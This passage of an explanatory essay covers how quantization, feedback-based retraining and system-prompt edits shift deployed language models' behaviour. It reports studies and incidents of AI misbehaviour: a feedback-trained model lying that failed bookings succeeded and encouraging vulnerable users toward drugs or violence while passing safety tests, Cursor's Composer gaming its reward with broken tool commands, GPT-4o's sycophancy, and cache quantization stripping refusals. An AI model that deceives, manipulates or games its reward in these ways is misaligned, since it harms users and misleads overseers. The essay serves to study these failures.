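Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, turn this into an equation. Call the number of flips the volume, and let *f* be the share of them that are improvements. On a benchmark with *N* questions,

$$\text{change in score} = \frac{\text{volume} \times (2f - 1)}{N}$$

If quantization flips *N* answers between right and wrong, and a fraction *f* of those flips are from wrong to right, the model gains *f* × *N* correct answers and loses (1 − *f*) × *N*. The net change is (2*f* − 1) × *N*. With 60 flips in 1,000 questions, the score stays the same if *f* is 0.5. If *f* is 0.4, the model gains 24 correct answers and loses 36, which lowers the score by 1.2 percentage points.

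Even that loss might be due to chance. If each of the 60 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 36 would occur about 16% of the time. Showing that a model has got better or worse takes many flips or a very lopsided split, so a flip on a single question isn't enough.

Running a full set of benchmarks on every candidate is expensive, so engineers often use a cheaper measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the original gives token *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the copy gives it *q<sub>i</sub>*, then

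$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the copy assigns less probability to tokens that the original favours. Engineers run the same text through both models and average the result over all positions.

In the business plan example, the original model continues "The plan is" with "risky" 9% of the time. If a copy did so only 3.5% of the time, or about 18% of the time, with the other two words keeping their proportions, the KL divergence would be 0.031 in either case. The KL divergence is the same even though the first copy is more flattering than the original and the second is harsher.

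Nikolić and colleagues tested how well KL divergence predicts quality, using 28 quantized versions of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights and 41 versions of Devstral, a programming model with 24 billion. Across all versions, the rank correlation between KL divergence and the average benchmark score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Most of this correlation came from badly damaged versions with two or three bits per weight. Among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral versions closest to the original, the ones a provider would consider, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither differed significantly from zero. KL divergence still predicted the number of flips in this group (with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55), but it did not reliably predict how many of them were improvements.

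Some of this result is expected, because versions that all score within a point or so of each other differ largely by chance, which no measure can predict. The groups are also small, and Nikolić and colleagues warn that the true correlation may not be exactly zero. They work for ByteShape, a company that makes one of the quantized versions in the study. However, they got the same pattern with 14 variants of the measure, and again when they defined "close to the original" by score instead of KL divergence. The practical advice seems sound: a high KL divergence is a good reason to reject a copy, but a low one doesn't show that the copy is as good as the original.

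### Refusals

A model's accuracy can clearly get better or worse, and providers check it. But a model can also become stricter or laxer about refusing harmful requests without any effect on its mathematics score. The most careful study of this is Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, which covers three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

Kaya sent the same requests to the original model and each quantized version at temperature zero, then compared the replies in pairs. In the first test, Kaya gave the model harmful requests together with the opening words of a cooperative reply, to see whether it would continue. In the second, the model got 400 requests worded to get around its safeguards and wrote the whole reply itself. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the request asked.

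The 8-bit versions served as a baseline. They predict text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet in the first test only 7–35% of their replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the requests. The overall rates changed by only −1.2 to +0.7 points, which is within the range of chance. If a user's request was answered last month and refused today, they have seen one such change of label, which is not evidence that the model has become stricter.

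At 4 bits, the compliance rates of two of the three models shifted, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the 400 requests before quantization and 34.8% after. Of the 67 labels that flipped, 54 changed towards not complying and 13 towards complying. If flips were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million times. Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in the test with the prepared opening. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

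After quantization, Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 percentage points on harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones, so its lower figure doesn't mean that quantization made it safer. Kaya treats this comparison as exploratory.

To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had this effect, Kaya built altered models using the rounding error in each weight of the 4-bit version. In one model, Kaya reversed the sign of every error. In others, Kaya shuffled the errors among neighbouring weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size. The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, for the two cases in which a model had shifted.

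| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, no opening |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, standard rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same errors, signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit, AWQ method | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M method | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Reversing the errors reversed the direction of the estimated shifts, though neither reversed result is significant on its own. The shuffled and random versions averaged close to zero. This suggests that the particular pattern of errors, rather than their size, determines which way a model moves. Size still affects how far a model can move, as random errors of this size shifted Llama's refusals by between −7.3 and +6.5 points across six versions. Six draws is a small sample, however, and for Llama alone the shuffled versions averaged almost half of the real shift.

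The last two rows matter most for anyone who runs such models. Both methods produce 4-bit versions of the same original models, but AWQ reproduced only the shift in Qwen, and Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models on personal computers, reproduced neither shift. This difference between methods probably explains why earlier studies of quantization and refusal contradict each other, since each tested different builds. The models' ability to predict text did not reveal the shifts either. Kaya also built a version of Llama with errors half as large as the real ones, which predicted text almost as well as the original but already complied 5.8 points less often.

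The size of the shift in Qwen is uncertain. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which version had written them, and the shift by these labels was 19.4 points, with a range from 6 to 33. The judge missed many replies that had only just begun to comply when they reached the length limit. The shift is in the same direction whether measured by the judge or by Kaya's labels.

Compressing the stored context, or KV cache, can do more harm than rounding the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded only the cache of eleven models, leaving the weights unchanged, and counted how many of each original model's refusals turned into compliance. Models lost their refusals at very different levels of compression. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 15.2%, while Gemma-2-9B was safe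 down to 3 bits and then lost 91.8% at 2. Mistral's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 3% higher than normal, so an engineer monitoring it would not have noticed the lost refusals. Qwen's perplexity rose by a factor of 1,803 at 6 bits, a failure that any test would have caught.

Xu and colleagues also found losses at 8 bits. In vLLM, one 8-bit cache format turned 30.3% of the Qwen model's refusals into compliance, and a more precise one turned 7.1%. These figures don't account for changes from compliance to refusal. In Kaya's study, harmless 8-bit rounding changed 3–10% of the labels, and these changes cancelled out, so the 7.1% might partly be the same kind of noise. The 30.3% is too large to be explained that way. It is a clear exception to the rule that 8 bits are safe, though it comes from a single model that is unusually sensitive to cache rounding.

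### Bias, wording and length

Studies of social bias have also found that many answers change while overall scores stay steady. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of questions in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, 13–14% of responses in two multiple-choice sets switched between biased and unbiased, as did 21% in a set of longer conversations.

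Quantization mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence. In most of the multiple-choice sets, 10–20% of the low-confidence answers changed, compared with less than 2% of the confident ones. Hua and colleagues then trained a small model to be less confident and quantized it again, and more of its answers changed. This supports Dutta and colleagues' explanation for right and wrong answers, that rounding mainly changes the answer when the top choices are nearly tied.

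Overall scores changed significantly in 2% of the comparisons at 8 bits and in 9–13% at 4 bits, about equally often for better and for worse. An average can hide a big change for one group. In one 4-bit version of the smallest model, biased answers to questions about men rose by 18.6 points, compared with an average of 1.6 over all the models. In a version of a larger model, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points, though this was a change of only nine answers out of 64. Both figures are the extremes of a very large number of combinations, so they don't show how quantization generally affects bias towards either group.

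*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in four models with 8 or 14 billion weights, stereotypes and unfair decisions in generated text became slightly more common with stronger quantization, while toxic language became rarer. When prompted to write toxic text, one Qwen model did so in 56.5% of cases before quantization, 50.4% with 4-bit AWQ weights and 25.6% with 4-bit GPTQ weights. These trends are clearest in the most aggressive formats, such as 3-bit weights, which Hua and colleagues did not test. The 4-bit results are mixed, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. At 8 bits, most measures stayed close to the original model's. Some of the drop in toxicity may also reflect lost ability, because strongly quantized models gave fewer useful answers and followed instructions less well.

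Quantization changes a model's wording much more than its content. Hua and colleagues found that quantized models kept only about 30–50% of the original model's wording in open-ended answers, and that most diverged from it within the first quarter of the text. The quantized models made about as many language errors as the original. Kurtić and colleagues found that their larger quantized models stayed close to the original's word choice, while the smaller ones restructured sentences but preserved the meaning. Users can't infer quantization from new phrasing, because a change in server load also changes the wording of many answers.

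Complaints about declining models often mention shorter, lazier answers. Ordinary quantization seems to have only a small effect of this kind. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-weight reasoning model averaged 2,061 tokens per answer on 750 questions at full precision. The average was 0.25% lower with an 8-bit method, and 3.4% and 5.4% lower with two others. In Hua and colleagues' study, the changes in length varied unpredictably around zero.

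Severe rounding can instead make answers longer. Some recent models replace part of the cache with a recurrent state, a running memory of fixed size. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that when researchers rounded this memory uniformly to 4 bits in a Kimi model, the model wrote 63,400 tokens on average on AIME problems, close to the limit of 65,536, and got almost none of them right. A provider would almost certainly notice that failure, but could easily miss slightly shorter answers in testing.

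### Larger models and 8-bit formats

Nearly all the evidence on refusals and bias comes from models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Rounding seems to affect larger models less, at least on questions with a right answer. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, 4-bit AWQ changed 8.5% of the smallest Llama 2 model's right answers on MMLU, 6.0% of the middle-sized model's and 3.8% of the largest model's. The largest still had flips on 3–8% of questions across the 4-bit tests. Hua and colleagues found that larger models had no such advantage on bias between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, so the advantage may appear only at larger sizes or may not extend to this kind of behaviour.

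Benchmark scores change little with 8-bit formats. In *Sable* (2026), two simulated 8-bit versions of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model lost at most 0.2 points on MMLU and 0.4 on GSM8K. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) even reports small but significant gains on agentic tasks for 8-bit versions of Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 70 billion. Rounding can't add knowledge, so these gains probably arose because more results happened to flip from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

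Models quantized to the same number of bits can differ widely in how well the rounding was done. Dutta and colleagues found that one 8-bit method changed 36% of the right answers of the 34-billion-weight Yi model, while another changed 1.6%. An earlier study had found that an 8-bit version of the largest Llama 3.1 lost 10 points on a set of hard benchmarks. Kurtić and colleagues tuned their own version in the same format more carefully, and it lost only 0.7 points.

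The same mechanism applies to large commercial models, because every language model has near-ties and rounding will reverse some of them. In any model, the score can stay the same even when many answers flip. But the sizes and directions of the shifts differed between builds of a single small model, so they can't be used to predict what would happen to GPT-6 or Claude. Developers of large commercial models can also train them to tolerate rounding, which none of these studies tested, and can compare the quantized version with the original before release. The results apply more directly to companies that run small or medium-sized open models, often in 4-bit or 8-bit versions made by someone else.

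Quantization causes drift only if the format changes while the model is in service. A model that has run in 8 bits since launch may differ from the version its developer evaluated, but its users have only ever used the 8-bit version.

A provider that switches formats can look for a shift in behaviour by sending the same requests to both versions, as Kaya did. Smaller shifts take more requests to detect. If about 15% of the labels flip, as in the 4-bit tests, around 120 requests are enough to detect a 10-point shift four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a one-point shift as reliably would take about 12,000 requests.

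## How does training on user feedback shift a model's behaviour?

Developers can train a model further, partly on users' reactions. This gives the model new weights, whereas quantization only rounds the existing ones. The reactions serve as a reward signal, a score that training uses to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that developers normally release a model as a fixed object that learns nothing from its later conversations. A thumbs-down therefore does not change the model that gave the answer. The weights change only when the developer trains and deploys a new version, so drift caused by feedback comes in steps, which may be months or only hours apart.

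### From a click to a reward

Some apps show two answers side by side and record which one the user picks. With many such choices, a developer can train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score *r*. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer that wins 73% of the time therefore scores 1 point more than its rival.

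Thumbs and heart reactions each apply to a single answer. A developer can train a model on these reactions to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up, then use that prediction as the score. Programming tools can check whether a user accepts a suggested edit and whether the code is still there later. A company can also reward answers after which people keep talking or come back the next day.

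A user's next message often carries more information than a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to train on these messages. The method gives the model the user's message, for example a complaint about the tone, to find how it would have answered with that information. It then trains the model towards that answer. Training on real conversations from the public WildChat collection improved instruction-following without degrading other abilities.

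In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt and learns from their scores. OpenAI combines several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model's behaviour.

### When does the flattering answer win?

Suppose the model can answer the question about the business plan in two ways. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward, which measures quality, and 0.5 on user approval. The flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has the weight *w* and the primary reward has the rest, the totals are

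$$\text{candid: } 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The two are equal at *w* = 1/3. If approval carries more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer wins.

Training doesn't make the model give the winning answer every time. Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the old model, so that the pursuit of reward doesn't ruin its other abilities. The penalty is the KL divergence between the new and old models, multiplied by a number β that sets its strength. The best possible trade-off has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as their starting point (their β is the inverse of the one here):

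$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The new probability of each answer *y* to a prompt *x* is its old probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), then divided by the total of these products over all answers so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old model flatters 20% of the time and β is 0.1. The table shows how often it flatters after each of three rounds of training, with each round starting from the previous round's result.

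| Weight of approval | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 17% | 14% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% |

A modest change in the weight reverses the direction of the shift. The effects of successive rounds also compound, because each round multiplies by the same factor again. Three rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty a third as strong. Each round moves the model only a short distance from its predecessor, but nothing limits the total distance from the original. If every round instead penalized distance from the original model, with the same rewards, the model would stay at 40%.

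How closely a product follows this pattern depends on where each update starts. OpenAI describes its updates as starting from a pre-trained base model, so a new version doesn't directly inherit the last one's habits, though existing models write some of its training examples. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that restarting from the base model was the most robust choice in simulations of repeated training. It also found that the gap between the learned reward and the true goal shrank with each round, though gains levelled off after about three rounds. But the simulated feedback came from a "gold-standard" reward that defined the true goal. If real users tend to approve of flattery, new ratings will repeat that bias.

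Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. With light training, this happens whenever agreeing answers get a higher reward on average than correcting ones. The shift is largest when the model starts out about equally likely to agree or correct, and close to zero when it already corrects the user almost every time. The effect of strong training is harder to predict, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make the model agree more even when correcting answers have the higher average reward.

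To see how common such rewards are, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then used a reward model to choose the best of several answers. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

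### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of feedback going wrong is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

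OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o all focused on personality and helpfulness. For such updates, the company often tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them. The candidate adjustments in this update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The two-answer example shows how this can happen. Suppose three new signals all favour the flattering answer as strongly as user approval does, and each takes 15% of the total weight. Adding any one of them leaves the candid answer ahead, by 0.755 to 0.645. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.735 to 0.665, so testing the changes one at a time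 would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for a while and was researching related problems. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive test results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

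The *New York Times* reported a similar account after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper's finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns. The company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from two days of usage data and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

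The sequence of events is well documented, but the cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have played a part, and it said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, earlier the same week, OpenAI gave the simpler explanation that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would show how much that signal contributed, but OpenAI reported no such experiment.

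It is also unclear how new the signal was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected thumbs ratings for years but was apparently using them in this way for the first time. Yet the first statement describes such ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. The April change may have used the ratings in a new way or given them more weight.

Some of the trouble may have started before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. If flattery was already contributing to these conversations, returning to the previous version would have reversed only the latest increase in flattery.

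OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testing by hand, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its first statement had also included a plan to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That plan is the only commitment that would make a bad update less likely to be produced, since the others mostly concern how the company notices one.

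### How strongly do ratings favour agreement?

People tend to rate flattery highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. Participants rated the quality of a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher than that of a non-sycophantic model's answers, and they trusted the sycophantic model more.

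The data that developers train on contain a similar but weaker preference. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. They described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and calculated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

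Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception to a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, though for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. When Anthropic trained Claude 2 with this reward model, only some kinds of sycophancy increased. Claude 2 had already been sycophantic before that stage began, so human ratings can't be the only source.

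Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three collections of human choices. They first calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. This gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's collection, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare models) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

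Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's collection and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena votes come from ordinary users and are probably the closest of the three to ratings in a chat app. The larger gap in Arena fits the conjecture, but the three collections differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested it directly.

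A weak preference in the data can also become a strong one in the model. In Anthropic's collection, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons that were not ties. If answers differed in nothing else, this would give a reward gap of 0.35 under the Bradley–Terry formula. With β at 0.1, a single round of training would then raise the share of agreeable answers from 20% to 90%. Real answers differ in other ways too, which is one reason Claude 2's training had mixed effects.

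Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, including empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement. The instructions for supportiveness penalized answers that "challenge the user's position", although nobody had asked for that. The researchers trained one small Llama model on each set of instructions and another on a set that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps. When 20 qualities were picked at random, training for some increased sycophancy and training for others reduced it.

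### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' ratings. They used a small Llama model with normal safety training, and other language models played the users. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, the simulated users rated some of them thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings.

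The model learned harmful habits within a few rounds. In one setting, it tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted to go back to drugs or violence rewarded the model for encouraging them, so it learned to do that.

Most real people would not reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even though the other 98% supplied nearly all the ratings, because the formula for the trained model applies separately to every prompt *x*. If the prompt contains clues about the user, the model can change its answers to one group without losing any reward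 from the rest. The researchers described the susceptible users in the prompts as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when they used other differences between users instead.

Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. Even if the model went from never encouraging the susceptible 2% of users to always encouraging them, the rate across all users would rise by only two percentage points. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with this mix of users scored the same as the original.

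Two remedies had limited success. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model behaved badly, which often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about the error and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

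The users were simulated, and they rewarded bad advice because the researchers had instructed them to. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to identify and exploit a small group of vulnerable users, but not how often real ratings would have that effect.

Even honest and polite users can mislead a model. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained very small models every night on the day's work, in 127 runs lasting between two weeks and a year. In most runs, the task was to buy products in a simulated shop. When the model was trained only on attempts that had actually succeeded, its score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

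Kongsilp then had a second model choose the lessons by reading users' reactions. This model counted thanks for failed attempts, such as "thank you so much for trying", as signs of success. Three of five runs were trained on one to three of these failures on the first night, fell to a score of 3 or less, and never recovered. A stricter version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 15.8% for the original, and four of its five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks. By day 60, those four had declined to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but two lessons a day may have been too few.

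Reading reactions correctly doesn't help if the users are mistaken. In a second task, the models handled customer service for airlines and shops. Customers couldn't see whether the changes they wanted had gone through, so they sincerely thanked the model for work it had not done, and 80% of the lessons were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. It also fell, to 13%, when lessons were chosen by the true outcome, so bad feedback accounts for only part of the loss. These models have at most 1.7 billion weights, and a few bad lessons might do less damage to a large model. But a rating can't contain information that the user doesn't have, whatever the model's size.

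### Products that retrain on live use

The programming tool Cursor has put frequent retraining into practice. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

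$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it.

The method needs data from the model it is updating, so Cursor deploys each new version, collects users' reactions and trains again. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

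Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can go live as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for serious regressions. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer messages expressing dissatisfaction, and answers came 10.3% faster. These small gains can add up quickly when a company makes several updates a day. A programmer may therefore use more than one set of weights under the same model name in one day.

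Composer also found two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting such examples as failures. The second exploit was harder to recognize. The model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, which is often the right thing to do. If Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply, and the model would have seemed more hesitant to users from week to week.

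Meta tested a more emotional signal, the heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Users do this for about one answer in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a third reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout. They tested three versions of a Llama model on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

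| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means a rise from 1,000 to 1,280 per million answers. The estimate for the middle version is also imprecise, with a plausible range from under 1% to almost 19%. The model's behaviour changed more visibly, becoming more cheerful in tone, with more exclamation marks. The biggest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

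As a side effect, the model learned to say goodbye early. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The model asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes answered unclear messages with one farewell after another. The predicted-heart score was also too low for justified refusals, which users seldom like, and did not reliably distinguish factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the other two rewards to compensate, but both scores still fell somewhat.

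### What feedback reveals

Companies accept these risks because real use exposes faults that tests miss. Han and colleagues argue that hired raters follow written guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want. Cursor's developers similarly say that simulated tasks can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer. Reactions to the GPT-4o update helped expose within two days what OpenAI's evaluations had missed, and complaints led Anthropic to its three faults of August 2025.

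Jackson and colleagues go further and argue that cheating is harder with real users. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score, whereas a programmer trying to finish a job will notice that it isn't done. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, and both of Composer's exploits were discovered. It is less convincing for personal advice. Someone who receives flattering praise for a business plan may be delighted that day and learn only a year later that the praise was wrong, long after the rating has entered the training data.

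Developers can also use feedback to evaluate a model without using it as a reward. Meta's predicted-heart score forecast changes in the number of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score to screen new versions before release, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score mainly measures positive tone. None of those ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, and in the live test of versions that had, hearts and helpfulness moved in opposite directions.

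## How do system prompts and product settings change behaviour while the weights stay fixed?

A provider can edit the system prompt or the default reasoning effort much faster than it can retrain a model, and the change reaches every conversation that uses that prompt or default. Even Cursor, which retrains its models unusually often, needs at least an hour and a half to turn users' reactions into new weights.

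### How one line affects every answer

The model computes every logit from text that includes the system prompt, so adding a line to the prompt can shift the logits at every step of every answer. The shift is usually tiny when the line is unrelated to the question.

Suppose a provider adds "Be candid about weaknesses" to its system prompt, and this raises the logit of "risky" by 1 in the answer about the business plan. In the original example, "promising", "sound" and "risky" had logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the new line raises the probability of "risky" from 9.0% to 21.2%. In a more enthusiastic model that gives "promising" a logit of 4 but is otherwise the same, the same change raises it from 1.7% to 4.5%. The probability more than doubles in both models, but users of the second would hardly notice.

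Models also differ in how strongly they react to an instruction, because developers train them on different examples. The same request for brevity may shorten one model's answers slightly but cause another to leave out information the user needs. A provider that moves an old prompt to a new model can't assume that each line will have the same effect.

An edit to the system prompt takes effect with the first request that contains the new text, and the provider can undo it just as quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI used such an edit as a quick way to curb GPT-4o's flattery before restoring the older version of the model.

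Sometimes a model copies its prompt almost word for word. The system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the example's reply, Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that he sent the same request and got nearly the same sentences back, including the axolotl. He wondered whether the example would make the model slightly more likely to mention axolotls in other conversations.

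### Quick repairs and new rules

Developers often use the prompt to correct a fault that they haven't yet trained out of the model. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, calls these instructions "hot-fixes". When Anthropic wrote the prompt for Claude 4, it removed every hot-fix he had identified in Claude 3.7's prompt. The new model could count the r's in "strawberry", a well-known trick question, without help.

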